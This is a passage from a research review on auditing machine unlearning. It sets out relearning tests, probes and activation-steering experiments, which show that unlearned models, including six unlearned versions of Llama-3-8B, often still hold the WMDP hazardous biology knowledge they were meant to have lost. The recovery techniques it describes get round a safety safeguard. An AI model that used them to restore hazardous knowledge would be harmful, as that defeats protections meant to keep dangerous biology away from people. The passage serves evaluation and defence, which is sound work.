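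In this design, the training material still concerns the same author or the same list, so it could contain a clue to the tested answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by training on some forgotten facts and testing on others that are independent of them. For example, knowing that one invented person was born in 1965 doesn't help anyone infer when another was born. If training on the first birthday lets the model recall the second, the model must already have stored it.

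They similarly define removal as zero mutual information between the unlearned parameters and the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the parameters of a model that had fully unlearned the year should not be predictably different.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of multiple-choice questions, on the years of historical events, general exam subjects, WMDP topics and the birth years of invented people. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, unlearned all five, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Their measure was

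recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after training ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same training

The recovery rate was at least 88% for RMU, for gradient ascent plus retain training, and for training on wrong answers, when the unlearning had done little damage elsewhere. Lucky guesses inflate this rate slightly. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, which is 83% of the original's knowledge after correcting for guessing. A model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of about 31%.

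Two controls support the result. A model that had never learned the invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the test part after the same training, so the training taught it very little about the other birthdays. The second control was a model that certainly still stored the facts. The researchers taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 32%, and training on others from the same group brought it back to 92%.

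### Relearning with nothing to learn from

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues went further in *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025), testing whether unlearned models would recover knowledge without being trained on any forgotten examples. They made image classifiers forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, then trained the classifiers further on only the pictures they were supposed to keep. Several unlearning methods had lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about 50%, the same as a model retrained without those pictures. The further training raised accuracy to nearly 100% in the unlearned models but left the retrained model at about 50%. Since both had the same further training, new learning can't explain the difference.

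The test needed unusual pictures because any competent classifier recognises an ordinary aeroplane. Retrained and unlearned models both score almost perfectly on ordinary pictures before relearning begins, so relearning cannot reveal a difference between them. Language tests have the same problem with facts that a model can guess. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that methods which moved the parameters farther from the original model tended to resist relearning better, although the most resistant ones lost some accuracy on new pictures.

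*UNO* (2025) found that in image generators, forgotten faces came back more readily in unlearned models than in a retrained one, but forgotten handwritten digits came back less readily. *BLUR* (2025) found that relearning in language models worked better the more its material overlapped with the forgotten text. Closer material may be a better reminder, or it may simply teach the model more.

O'Brien and colleagues supply the missing reference for language models at full scale. Their filtered models, which had never trained on the hazardous biology, didn't improve on it after further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, whereas models that had learned the material and then undergone circuit breaking did. Harmless training therefore doesn't improve every model's performance on the hazardous material.

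Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean, and an oracle on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started with random parameters and was trained to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Both models imitated the oracle equally well, so the difference must come from what the bilingual model's parameters already contained. Because the relearning used Korean text directly, the head start could reflect a general readiness to learn Korean rather than particular remembered facts.

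### Six unlearned versions of one model

In August 2026, a researcher compared six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each the product of a different method and all meant to have lost the biology in WMDP. The original model scored 73.2% on those questions. One of the tests was to train each version on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology:

| Method | WMDP biology, before | After | General knowledge (MMLU), before | After |
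|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| "I don't know" training | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gradient ascent plus retain training | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

ILU is an addition that aims to make unlearning survive later training, and both versions with it regained less than their counterparts without it.

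RMU is the clearest failure. Its biology score rose by 41 points while its general score fell slightly. The model could already handle exam questions, as its general score shows, and mathematics lessons can't have taught it biology, so it must have kept that knowledge. In the last row, both scores began near the 25% expected from guessing and rose together, which suggests that the lessons repaired a broken model. That model must also have kept its biology knowledge, since it ended up doing as well on biology as on everything else.

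The smaller gains may not come from knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model scored 39.9% on the same questions, helped by clues in the answer options. An unlearned model that scores 27% isn't using those clues, and further training could restore its ability to do so. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but by this standard the 40.4% and 44.3% in the table are close to what a model without the knowledge would score, and RMU's 69.5% is far above it.

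The researcher also tried two changes to the models' activations. One switched off refusals, to test whether the models were declining to use what they knew. It worked cleanly on only one version, RMU with ILU, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to zero and the biology score didn't rise. The other change targeted activity associated with the forgotten topic. It raised the score from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU, from 34.3% to 57.9% for RMU with ILU, and from 26.6% to 56.4% for NPO, while general scores stayed flat. Comparable changes in random directions had no significant effect.

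A higher score doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. The NPO model's output was incoherent whatever the researcher asked. For the two RMU versions, the researcher read a sample of the answers that became correct after the second change to the activations, and judged that only 40% and 47% had sound reasoning. The rest contradicted the chosen option or gave no support for it. Among answers that had been correct all along, the figures were 63% and 60%. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the existing damage to the models rather than from the recovery.

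These samples were small. The percentages are consistent with about 30 answers in each group. At that size, the true figure behind the 40% could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%, and the gap between 40% and 63% could be chance. An even smaller check after the mathematics training gave similar results, but the researcher knew which answers were which. The comparison also covers only one base model and one kind of unrelated training.

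### What a null result can show

When a probe finds nothing, or a model relearns no faster than its reference, the strength of the evidence that a fact is gone depends on how often the test detects facts that are still there. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that unlearning removed a fact or suppressed it. If the test detects 90% of suppressed facts and never raises a false alarm, a null result lowers the chance of suppression from 50% to 9%. If it detects only half of them, the chance falls only to 33%.

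Testers can estimate the detection rate by hiding facts on purpose, as Deeb and Roger did, but the estimate only applies to facts hidden in a similar way. For example, Kaleem validated linear probes on models whose lower layers had stayed frozen during unlearning. On a scale where 0 is the reference model and 1 is a model that openly knows the facts, those models scored between 0.78 and 1.00 at one middle layer, so the probes could clearly detect suppressed knowledge. At the same layer, models unlearned with NPO scored between 0.01 and 0.11, and those unlearned with RMU scored 0.00. This looks like complete removal, yet both kinds of model relearned the facts quickly.

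For RMU, the logit lens showed a partial trace of the answers in the middle layers, which the probes had missed. For NPO, its scores for the right answers were even lower than in the reference model. Jang and colleagues also found that linear probes recovered nothing meaningful after RMU, even though the biology score under that method rose to 69.5% after the model was taught arithmetic.

Relearning tests can also miss knowledge that a probe finds. A model unlearned with Amnesiac never relearned the forgotten class within the time allowed, although a probe could identify far more of the forgotten images in it than in a retrained model. Some methods are also designed to slow further training, which would produce a null result even if they removed nothing. Deeb and Roger tested one of these methods and still recovered the facts, but they point out that their test could fail if unlearning hid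 each fact in a separate part of the model, because training on some facts would then not help recover the others.

The tests tend to agree. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found strong positive correlations between the information left in a model's activations and the success of two recovery attacks. A second null result is less informative than the first because tests that agree also tend to miss the same things.

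New tests also keep finding knowledge that older ones missed. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) added imperceptible noise to images that classifiers had unlearned, and the classifiers still recognised about 8% of them in one dataset and 11% in another. Proving that a model is ignorant would require running every possible test, which nobody can do. A single well-controlled test that recovers a fact can prove that the fact survived, but a test that finds nothing can only rule out the kinds of storage it is known to detect, in amounts large enough for it to measure.
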